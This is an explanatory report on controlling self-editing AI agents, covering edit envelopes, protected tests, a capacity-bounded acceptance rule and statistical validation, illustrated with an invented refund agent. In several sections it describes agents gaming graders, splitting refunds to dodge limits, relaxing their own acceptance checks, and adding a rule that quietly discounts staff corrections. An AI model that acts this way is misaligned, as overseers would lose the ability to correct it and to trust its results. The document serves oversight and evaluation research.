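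The company could avoid the comparison by tying the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its instructions, model, tools and memory. Any change would then cancel the credentials until somebody authorized the agent again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests this as a direction for research. The method would catch the edit from "Ask" to "Tell", but it would also stop the agent for a corrected spelling mistake. Hope, the public copy of Ouroboros, would have needed a new authorization almost seven times a day.

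### Keeping the tests and approval rules out of reach

An agent writing its own changes matters less if it cannot also approve them. Gong and colleagues recommend four controls for self-improving systems: limits on what the system may modify, tests before a change takes effect, verification and approval by someone other than the proposer, and records that make recovery possible. A device plan has versions of all four, although the manufacturer judges its own test results. An agent needs a stricter separation between proposer and approver. Gong and colleagues say that any change to the tests or the update procedure should be approved only by an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.

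They also want to limit what information may shape future edits. This matters for any agent that talks to the public, because a customer might write that "the shop always refunds without a receipt" and the agent might save that as a fact about the shop.

Developers of self-editing agents already build some of these boundaries. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent may edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. The evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model and the budget for rounds of improvement stay fixed, partly to prevent the agent from gaming its evaluation. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, an agent may freely edit files in the user's workflow and data folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions.

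*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent cannot change a skill once it has loaded it. Every attempted change goes to a human operator and into a permanent log, and an approved change becomes a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. This would suit an agent that edits a skill once a month, but if an agent rewrote one after every task, its operator would have to review changes full time.

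A check can be weak even if the agent cannot alter it. In *Exo* (2026), an agent can rewrite its own code while running, and a separate guardian program decides whether to activate the new version, but by default the guardian checks only that the code builds. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, has firmer rules. It rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file, and it holds edits with suspiciously large gains for review. Even so, its operators had written two flawed hidden tests, which were exploitable without any tampering for a full round of improvement before the operators fixed them.

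Companies may also use a language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites early evidence that judges from different model families share errors, so a second model may approve the first one's mistakes. It proposes that manufacturers who let a judge select an update under a device plan should document a separate clinical evaluation of that update. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper does not specify what evidence such an update needs.

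### Who may change a decision

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) separates the power to make a decision from the power to change how it is made, which he calls revision authority. A learned program may choose thousands of times a second which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, yet have no power to alter itself. Similarly, a shop could let an agent decide every refund claim under $100 but reserve the power to change that limit.

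Tan ranks systems by how much of themselves they are allowed to revise. A self-tuning system adjusts settings within a fixed program, a self-rewriting one replaces the program but keeps its interfaces, and a self-architecting one redesigns the whole system. He would allow an AI to rewrite programs by itself only if people keep control of the system's purpose and its standard of correctness, every revision passes verification, and a verified fallback stays available. He cites as a precedent self-driving cars that operate without human backup, but only in the areas, weather and types of road that people have set for them.

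He writes about software such as caches and schedulers, where a developer can replay recorded work against a new version and measure the result. A refund agent is harder to verify that way, because customers would have answered differently if the agent had asked different questions. Rolling back a change is also less effective, because the shop can restore last week's skill file but may not recover money the agent has already paid out.

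A self-architecting system can rewrite the procedure used to verify it. Tan argues that people must still be able to audit the new procedure, which limits any redesign to what they can understand. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that a guarantee about self-modification holds only relative to a standard that stays stable while somebody applies it. An agent's envelope, the declared region within which it may edit itself, therefore has to exclude the rules that define the envelope.

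### An envelope for a refund agent

The following example is invented. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests and gives it no other work. The agent can read orders and delivery records, exchange messages with customers and pay refunds of up to $100. A manager must approve larger ones. The agent follows a refund skill, which it may edit at the end of each day. The shop's envelope permits three types of edit:

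1. The agent may reword its questions and explanations, as long as they describe the shop's refund policy accurately.
2. It may add or reorder steps that only read information, such as checking the courier's tracking page before asking for a photograph.
3. It may add up to 30 examples of how to classify a claim under the existing reasons for a refund, each from a closed case that an employee has reviewed.

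The shop also lists four effects that no edit may have.

| Prohibited effect | How the shop enforces the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds more than $100 on an order without a manager's approval | The payment software adds up all refunds on the order and refuses the excess |
| The agent gains a tool, a data source or a permission | Only the shop's technical staff can change the agent's account |
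| The agent alters its tests, its logs, the envelope, or the means by which staff correct or stop it | The shop stores these where the agent cannot write |
| The agent changes who is entitled to a refund | The shop runs the edited agent on test claims, and an employee reads the edit |

The payment rule works even if the agent deletes the manager's approval step from its skill, because the payment will fail without that approval. The software has to add up the refunds on each order, since the agent might otherwise learn to pay $240 as three refunds of $80. The rules on accounts and storage also hold no matter what the agent writes in its skill.

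The rule on entitlement is weaker. Suppose the agent changes "When did your parcel arrive?" to "Did your parcel arrive late?" More customers will say their parcel was late, and the shop will start to refund people whose parcels came on time, even though the edit looks permitted because it only rewords a question. The shop can discover this only by testing the agent's decisions, so the value of the rule depends on whether the tests can keep up with the edits.

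None of the permitted edit types lets the agent delete anything, because a model tidying its skill could delete the shop's own rules first. As a result, the file only grows, and an employee has to prune it now and then.

An envelope needs a default rule that any edit not on the permitted list requires approval, because an edit can fall outside the envelope without breaking any of the four prohibitions. For example, customers who return a kettle often ask which one to buy instead, so the agent writes itself a skill for recommending replacements. It can already read product details in old orders and send messages. No money moves, and the refund policy stays the same. But the shop approved the agent to handle refunds and has no tests for sales advice, so the edit must wait until somebody revises the envelope. The manufacturer of the intensive care monitor was in the same position when its retrained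 model turned out to predict instability.

This judgment is easy because the agent's job is narrow. If the agent also ordered stock and wrote advertisements, the shop would need permitted types of edits and tests for each job, and it could hardly call sales advice a new purpose.

### The Two-Gate rule

The shop's limit of 30 examples resembles a mathematically proven rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, studied agents that accept any change that raises their score. Such an agent may become so flexible that it fits its past cases perfectly but learns nothing that applies to new ones.

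The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the flexibility, or capacity, of a family of rules as the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. A rule that grants a refund if a customer complains within some number of days has a capacity of one. The agent can move the cut-off to accept or reject any single claim, but it can never accept a later complaint while rejecting an earlier one. If the agent may write a separate exception for each customer, its capacity is unlimited, and a perfect record on past claims is no evidence about the next one.

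The central theorem concerns guarantees that hold whatever the data look like. An agent that modifies itself keeps such a guarantee of being able to learn if and only if one finite limit applies to the capacity of everything its edits could turn it into. The Two-Gate rule enforces such a limit by accepting an edit only if it passes two tests:

validation error of the new version ≤ validation error of the old version − (2ε + τ)

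capacity of the family of versions the agent may reach ≤ K

The validation error is measured on cases not used in training. The margin τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The allowance ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any version in the permitted family. It counts twice because the measurements may overstate the old version's error and understate the new version's. The cap K depends on how much training data the agent has.

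Suppose the old version gets 20% of cases wrong on the validation set, ε is three percentage points and τ is one. The new version must get no more than 13% wrong. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, so the number of accepted edits cannot exceed the gap between the agent's true error and that of the best permitted version, divided by τ. An agent with a true error of 20% and a best possible error of 10% could make at most ten accepted edits. In a numerical experiment, a learner that followed the rule finished with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one whose capacity grew freely.

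Under the proof, the agent may also reuse the validation cases for any number of edits, provided the company fixes the family of permitted versions, the cap and the thresholds before looking at those cases. The allowance ε covers every permitted version at once, so the company does not have to divide an error budget among the tests.

### Do skill files meet the theorem's assumptions?

That freedom makes an allowance, ε, necessary. Apart from a constant factor, ε equals √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where K is the largest number of cases that the permitted versions of the skill can label in every possible way, n is the number of validation cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the allowance is too small. If the refund agent may only choose among 1,000 versions that the shop has written in advance, K is at most about 10, because labeling eleven cases in every possible way would take 2,048 versions.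 For ε of three points and δ of 5%, the shop needs roughly 14,000 validation cases, leaving out the constant factor.

Now suppose the agent may write any text of up to 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 128. There are about 2 to the power of 14,000 such texts, so the capacity is at most about 14,000. Because that is finite, the theorem still holds, but the shop would need more than 15 million cases. The real capacity is probably far lower, because most of those texts are gibberish and many others mean the same thing. But nobody knows how to calculate it, and the guarantee requires a proven upper bound.

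Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest simpler stand-ins for capacity, such as the size of a tool-using agent's function library. Their theorem requires any stand-in to be at least as large as the true capacity. A count of skills does not meet that condition, because one skill can contain many exceptions.

Other assumptions fit badly too. The theorem requires independent cases from a distribution that never changes, but dishonest customers will learn which stories the agent believes. It requires validation cases that have not influenced the edits, which the shop can arrange by hiding those cases from the agent. It also covers only one kind of change at a time, such as a change to the learning procedure or to the range of possible rules. Wang, Dorchen and Jin expect real agents to change several parts at once. The limit must then apply to the combined capacity of the whole system, and they leave open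 how to measure it.

The Two-Gate rule also judges edits by average error, so an edit that improved decisions on 500 small claims could pass even if it broke the approval rule for one large claim. The Two-Gate rule would reject an edit that shortened a skill without changing its results, which a device plan with a non-inferiority margin could allow. For skill files, it is best taken as an argument for small, fixed menus of edits, since it does not certify free rewriting.

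### Will the agent stay correctable?

The same three researchers have since argued that passing tests today is not enough evidence that a self-editing agent is safe. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call an agent "teachable" if it can still take in human corrections after any sequence of permitted self-edits. They worry that an agent that learns from both task rewards and human correction may gradually give the corrections less weight while still doing its job well, so tests of its behavior would not reveal the problem.

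The refund agent could do this by adding one line to its skill saying that staff comments apply only to the claim they were made on. Its decisions on the test claims would stay the same. But if an employee explained a new kind of fraud a month later, the agent would reject that one claim and pay the next twenty like it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose testing for this directly, by giving the agent a fixed correction and checking whether its behavior changes on new cases that the correction should cover. They illustrate the problem with a small experiment on artificial data, in which one learner stopped training at a set limit and another continued well past it. Their accuracy was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%), but the same correction then improved the first by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. The spread around each gain was several times larger than the difference between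 the two, so the experiment supports the claim only weakly. The argument does not depend on the experiment, because a test of current decisions does not measure how the agent responds to correction.

An agent that edits only text is easier to repair than one that retrains itself, because the owner can restore an old file and the underlying model has not changed. But the owner has to know which file to restore, and the agent may have copied a bad rule into other skills. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend recording what each update was based on and what was later built from it.

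Wang, Dorchen and Jin also insist that the agent must be unable to change the program that accepts or rejects its edits, which could, for example, run in protected software or be controlled by an outside approver. Otherwise the agent can relax the program's rules whenever they block an edit. The refund agent's envelope follows this advice by protecting the means of correction along with the tests, but only the test that Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose would catch the line about staff comments.

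### Proposals to borrow the device plan

Medical researchers have made the most direct connection between the plans and self-editing agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, calls the plan the "regulatory hinge" for systems that keep changing after approval, from supervised retraining to self-evolution. That seems optimistic, since no public plan is known to allow even automatic retraining. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that regulators' documents fairly clearly call for traceability and change control but do not explain how an agent's maker should turn records of the agent's actions, monitoring results and staff overrides into evidence a reviewer can use.

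Outside medicine, Kovrr's *Change Control for AI* (2026) recommends that any company write the three parts of a device plan for its AI systems. Kovrr sells software for managing AI risk, including a product that keeps these records. Its sample envelope permits retraining on fresh data of the same type, moving a threshold within a stated range, and revising prompts without expanding the intended use. Expanding the intended use, adding a new category of data, switching to another model family or removing human review would trigger a full reassessment. But Kovrr assumes people make the changes, and its advice does not cover a system that revises its own prompts.

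Proposals to regulate other AI on the FDA's model are older and usually concern approval before release. In 2019, *Wired* published an article calling for FDA-style trials of algorithms. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme for the most capable general-purpose models, and lists post-release changes to models among the risks that seem to require a regulator with approval powers. Financier Worldwide's *Rethinking AI governance in the age of agentic systems* is more cautious, noting that neither the FDA's nor the EU's framework was designed for agents and that autonomous systems may challenge assumptions behind both, such as meaningful human oversight.

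### Who answers for an edit where there is no regulator?

Most agents have no equivalent of the FDA, and even regulators of closely supervised industries leave many decisions to the companies. In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators published SR 26-2, their first joint revision since 2011 of their guidance on how banks should manage model risk. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. According to *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the software vendor Roval AI, the next sentence leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, defends the regulators' flexibility on the grounds that nobody can fully validate a model that keeps changing after release, but concludes that banks must actively manage the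 boundaries on its use.

A company that uses an agent is still likely to be held liable for the agent's mistakes. Backbone1, a vendor of agent controls, recounts that Air Canada was held liable in 2024 after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A company that let its agent rewrite the policy it explains to customers would probably be treated no more leniently. But liability comes after the harm and depends on somebody complaining, and customers who receive refunds they were not owed will not complain.

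A person at the company has to be responsible for the agent's edits, and Kovrr wants the record of each change to name an individual approver instead of a department. If an agent makes seven edits a day, that person cannot approve each one, so they should sign the envelope of permitted edits and answer for every edit it allows. For a device, the manufacturer drafts the plan and the FDA can refuse it. The shop has no outside reviewer, and the manager who wants faster refunds may also decide how much the agent can change. Two signatures from people with different interests, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* requires for wider permissions, would partly replace the missing regulator. If the shop bought the agent from a vendor, their contract should also state which of them approves the envelope, because each will have a reason to blame the other if the edits prove expensive.

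## Can an agent's self-edits be validated at the rate it makes them?

The online shop from the previous section probably can't test every edit its refund agent proposes, but it can test one combined version a week. Suppose the agent proposes 40 edits a week, all within its envelope (the limits the shop has declared). That is 2,080 edits a year, compared with four updates a year for a manufacturer that retrains its device every quarter. Hope, the public copy of Ouroboros, accepted about 47 changes to itself in an average week, so 40 isn't extreme.

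Some agent developers avoid the problem by not testing. Hermes Agent, as Guo and colleagues note, edits its skills without a test by default.

### A Modification Protocol for the refund agent

Most of a device's Modification Protocol carries over to the agent. For data management, the shop collects closed claims, each with an employee's verdict on whether the customer was owed a refund. Instead of retraining practices, the shop specifies when the agent may propose edits and what evidence the agent may use. For performance evaluation, the acceptance criterion is that the new version's share of correct decisions must not fall more than two percentage points below the old version's. The update procedures name the person who switches on a new skill file and explain how staff can restore the old one.

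The Impact Assessment is harder to adapt. The shop doesn't know the edits in advance, so it can assess only the three types of edit its envelope permits. It has to test particular edits to learn how they interact, and 40 edits form 780 pairs.

### Why agents are hard to test

An agent may decide the same claim differently on two attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time. Detecting a true gain of two points would take about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of one point would take about 36.

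*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a refund agent's inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. Inconsistency also makes edits harder to judge. If 10% of claims are borderline, and the agent decides each of those correctly four times out of five, two runs of the same unedited skill would disagree on 3.2% of all claims.

Long tasks make every test case expensive. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs in areas including coding, science and customer service, or roughly $1.84 a run. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, report similar prices for June 2026, when one pass through 500 programming tasks cost between $715 and $935 with three leading models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median bill for testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Published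 costs can be far off, though. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), correcting errors in the accounting for prompt caching, the reuse of text that a model has already processed, cut the listed cost of one run from $489 to $42. A refund conversation should cost much less than a programming task, partly because every run starts with nearly the same text, which can be cached.

Test cases also become outdated. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned a program on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. The refund agent's closed claims will become outdated too, as the shop changes its products and dishonest customers change their stories.

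Stored conversations can't show how customers would answer a reworded question, so the shop needs somebody to play the customer. A language model can do this if the shop gives it the facts of the order, but it may not react to a leading question as a real customer would.

Finally, the results have to be graded. A program can check whether the agent paid a refund that an employee had judged valid, but grading the quality of an explanation usually takes a person or another language model. Language models make mistakes as graders. While Tayebati and colleagues were developing their system for testing an agent's rules, 14% of the judges' explanations in a sample wrongly blamed the agent for harmless calls to the system's own tools. Clearer instructions cut this to 0.17%. If the shop's grader were wrong on a random 3% of runs, two versions that really disagree on 4% of claims would appear to disagree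 on about 9%, and the shop would need more than twice as many test cases.

### What makes testing easier

The shop has some advantages over a device manufacturer. It can rerun a closed claim at any hour without a patient or a specialist, and it can give both versions the same cases. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself at night and compares each edited copy with the previous night's version on the same tasks and random seeds. It uses short test episodes so that it can cover many tasks with the resources needed for a few full ones. One night, the agent changed the wrong part of itself, then made a change in the wrong direction, reversed it, and submitted the result only after five clear tests and a confirmation.

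The shop can also release a new version to a small share of customers first. If something goes wrong, it can restore the old skill file within minutes.

Shi and colleagues shortened tests by training a program to predict from an agent's early steps whether it would succeed, and stopping the run once the answer seemed clear. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps but shifted the agents' measured success rates by one to two percentage points on average. That error is almost as large as the shop's margin, though some of it might cancel out if it affected both versions alike.

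The other technique, from *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), stops the comparison early. The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets half of their money on the new version whenever only one version is right. The gambler's money grows by half if the new version is right and shrinks by half if the old one is. The test accepts the edit if the total reaches $20. If the edit is no better, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks at the results. Eight wins in a row are enough, but with one loss the new version needs ten wins. On small models that edited their own prompts, this test used about 18% fewer evaluations than a simple comparison of scores. Its guarantee covers each edit separately, so with 40 useless edits a week the shop should still expect up to two to pass on average.

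### How many claims each edit needs

The formula for a paired test is

n = ψ(z_α + z_β)² / δ²

where n is the number of claims and ψ is the share on which exactly one version decides correctly. Suppose ψ is 4%, the margin δ is two points, the one-sided error rate is 2.5% and the power is 80%. The shop then needs 0.04 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or 784 claims, and runs both versions on each. If it used different claims for the two versions, and the agent were right 95% of the time, it would need about 1,860 for each.

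If all 40 edits had lost the full two points, each would have a 2.5% chance of passing. With independent tests, at least one would pass in 64% of weeks. To bring the weekly risk back to 2.5%, the shop can divide that 2.5% evenly among the 40 edits and test each at the 0.0625% level. This raises z_α from 1.96 to about 3.23, so each edit needs about 1,650 claims.

| What the shop tests each week | Claims per test | Total |
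|---|---|---|
| 40 edits, each at a 2.5% error rate | 784 | 31,360 |
| 40 edits sharing a 2.5% error budget | 1,650 | 66,000 |
| One batch, 4% disagreement | 784 | 784 |
| One batch, 12% disagreement | 2,350 | 2,350 |

A shop with 1,000 claims a week would need more than a year to collect 66,000 new ones. It would therefore have to reuse the same 1,650 claims for every edit and tell the agent only whether an edit passed. The old version needs only one run on each claim, for a total of 67,650 runs a week. These would cost about $3,400 at five cents a run, an invented but plausible price for a short conversation, or about $124,000 at Kapoor and Stroebl's average price.

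Even then, eight of 40 harmless edits would fail by chance. The agent must not be able to keep resubmitting them unchanged until they pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that researchers may do something similar by choosing the best run after seeing the results.

### Three edits

Suppose the agent decides 95% of the claims correctly with its original skill, and the shop tests three edits on its 1,650 claims. Both the shop and the results are invented.

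The agent's first proposed edit is to check the courier's tracking page before asking for a photograph. The old and new versions give different answers on 66 claims. The new version is right on 40 and the old one on 26, a gain of 0.8 points. After allowing for chance at the strict error rate, the edit is unlikely to have lowered accuracy by more than about 0.7 points, so it passes.

The agent then changes "When did your parcel arrive?" to "Did your parcel arrive late?" The two versions again disagree on 66 claims, but the new one is right on only 12, so it loses 2.5 points and fails. The shop catches this only because its simulated customers tend to say yes to a leading question. The edit would have looked harmless if the shop had tested it on the recorded replies.

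In the third edit, the agent adds ten reviewed examples of damaged goods, all from claims where the customer had sent a photograph. Alone, this edit raises accuracy by 0.4 points and passes. When the shop combines it with the tracking edit, accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The agent now sees on the tracking page that the parcel arrived, finds that the claim resembles its examples, and pays before asking for a photograph. Neither edit causes this error alone, because without the tracking edit the agent asks for a photograph first, and without the new examples it has nothing to match the claim to.

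### Testing a week's edits together

The shop has to test the combined version in any case, so it could start there. Each week, it would combine all the edits that meet the envelope's rules into one new version and test that version once. If the new and old versions decide only 4% of claims differently, the test needs 784 claims. A batch of 40 edits will probably change more decisions than one edit, but even at 12%, 2,350 claims are enough. That is less than a tenth of what the shop would need to test the edits one by one, even without correcting for multiple tests.

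When edits are tested together, one bad edit can cause 39 good ones to be rejected, and a large improvement can hide a serious loss. If the batch fails, the shop can test each half and keep dividing until it finds the bad edit, which takes perhaps half a dozen more tests. This search works badly when two edits cause a problem only in combination, as with the tracking edit and the examples, because both halves may pass if the two are separated. The simplest remedy is to keep last week's version and let the agent propose the edits again in smaller groups.

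The shop also needs separate criteria for rare but important claims. A set of 784 ordinary claims might include only eight attempted frauds, so an edit that made the agent miss all eight would lower its score by only one point. Testing edits on a few hundred past frauds, with a separate acceptance criterion, would catch such an edit.

The shop must compare each weekly batch with the original version as well as with last week's. If every batch were half a percentage point less accurate than the version before it, each would have about a 56% chance of passing the 784-claim test, and about 29 would pass in a year. The agent's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 80%, even though no single batch lost more than the margin. With the comparison to the original, a version that has lost two points in total has only a 2.5% chance of passing.

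A skill is a text file, so the original is easy to keep, but the shop must also keep access to the language model that the original ran on. The comparison also needs more claims as the agent changes, reaching about 2,940 once the current and original versions disagree on 15% of claims.

The risk of passing a bad batch also accumulates over the year. If every weekly batch made performance worse by the full margin, the chance that at least one would pass in 52 weeks would be 73%. To keep the yearly risk at 2.5%, the shop would need about 1,720 claims for each weekly test at 4% disagreement, or about 5,150 at 12%. It would have to reuse many claims from week to week, but it could replace some with recent ones.

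### Who should own the tests

Tests that an agent can influence are weak evidence even if the statistics are sound. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest gains reported for agents that improve their own prompts and skills. Adding a single sentence reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence often told the agent how to satisfy a quirk of the grader, such as giving credit for only one answer format. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. If the shop used a language model to grade the refund agent's messages, the agent might learn that long apologies score well.

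Many systems draw their tests from the same source as their edits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes two skill-editing methods, SkillOpt and SkillBoost, that check new versions on cases from the agent's own training experience. Guo and colleagues mention another, SkillAxe, that grades an agent's runs against rules taken from the skill. If the agent deleted the requirement for a manager's approval from its refund skill, such a grader might not detect the problem, because the rule would also be missing from the grading.

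*SelfEvoSkill* (2026) takes a safer approach by building its checker from the task's stated requirements before any revision starts and keeping it fixed while the skill changes. Gong and colleagues warn that developers who revise a checker using outputs it previously approved may reinforce its blind spots with each round. Tayebati and colleagues also keep their checker out of the agent's reach, although they assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the system.

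For the refund agent, an employee who isn't judged on how quickly claims close should own the test set, the criteria and the graders. The agent must never see the test claims, but the shop draws its tests from closed claims, which the envelope also lets the agent use as examples. The owner should therefore divide the closed claims between the two uses before the agent uses any as examples, and delete from the agent's memory anything it recorded when it first handled a test claim. If an edit fails, the owner may learn why, but the agent should be told only that it failed.

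### What monitoring adds after release

Monitoring shows how real customers react, which replayed claims can't. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the FDA's 2025 guidance asks device manufacturers to state what will trigger a response and how often they will check. The details are still open for devices that use generative AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled (GenAI) Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, a 2025 presentation from the FDA's digital health center, Guerrieri asked what guardrails automatic updates should have and how manufacturers should monitor performance and inform users.

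The shop could track a few figures without grading any claims, such as the share of claims for late delivery. If that share doubles while the courier's records show no change, the agent may have started asking a leading question. The shop could also try each batch of edits on 100 of its 1,000 weekly claims. If errors rose from the usual five to about 15, it would probably notice and restore the old version.

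Monitoring is too slow to replace the pre-release test. To detect a two-point loss in live decisions, employees would have to review about 930 claims. At 100 a week, this would take more than nine weeks, and by then the agent would have released several more batches of edits. The shop would know that the agent had become worse but not which edits had caused it. Some of the reviewed claims could still replace old cases in the test set.

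### Does testing remove the benefit of fast learning?

Weekly testing gives up the advantage of learning from Monday's mistake by Tuesday only if the agent can tell on Monday night which edits are improvements. A supporter of self-editing agents who objected to weekly testing for this reason would be assuming the agent can do this.

Zeng and colleagues tested that assumption with 100 candidate skills for command-line tasks. When they scored each skill on one attempt per task, the usual practice, the scores picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Language models that judged the attempts did no better. Some of the skills were useful, but the selection could not find them. Using the best of the 100 for each task would have raised the agent's success rate by about three percentage points more than luck could explain.

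The same researchers tested two methods over many rounds, each keeping whichever version scored higher. The methods recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points on their own tests. When the researchers ran the resulting versions eight times on each task, the real change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. ZayxShawn found the same pattern in prompts. Agents that kept any higher-scoring edit adopted 13 to 21 changes per run even when no real improvement was available, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

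A stricter test can speed up learning by protecting what the agent has already learned. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counted the cases each edit fixed and those it broke, and accepted the edit only if the fixes clearly outnumbered the breakages. An edit with eight fixes and no breakages would pass, but five fixes and three breakages wouldn't be enough. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, this rule produced a higher final score than accepting any edit that raised the average. On one set of document questions, accepted edits had broken 42.8% of the answers the agent used to get right, and the new rule cut this to zero. The higher scores are weaker evidence than the drop in breakages, because Zeng and colleagues traced large gains on some of the same benchmarks to flaws in the grading.

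The delay does the shop little harm. If a good edit would improve accuracy by half a percentage point, holding it back for a week means five more wrong decisions in 1,000 claims. Releasing the leading question untested would cause 25 more wrong decisions every week until somebody noticed.

The objection holds for small improvements. The shop would need about 12,500 claims to prove that an edit gains half a point, so a rule that accepted only proven improvements would reject most useful edits. ZayxShawn saw a milder form of this loss when the strict test captured 14 of the 18 points available. The shop's two-point margin avoids the problem because an edit only has to be shown not to do much harm, but it also lets useless edits into the file, where they may crowd out better ones.

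A weekly test is also too slow for an emergency. If customers find a new way to cheat the shop on Monday, it shouldn't wait until Friday to respond. An employee can send every claim of that kind to a manager while the agent's proposed rule goes through the test. Honest customers with similar claims will wait longer for their money, so the employee should lift the restriction as soon as the rule passes.
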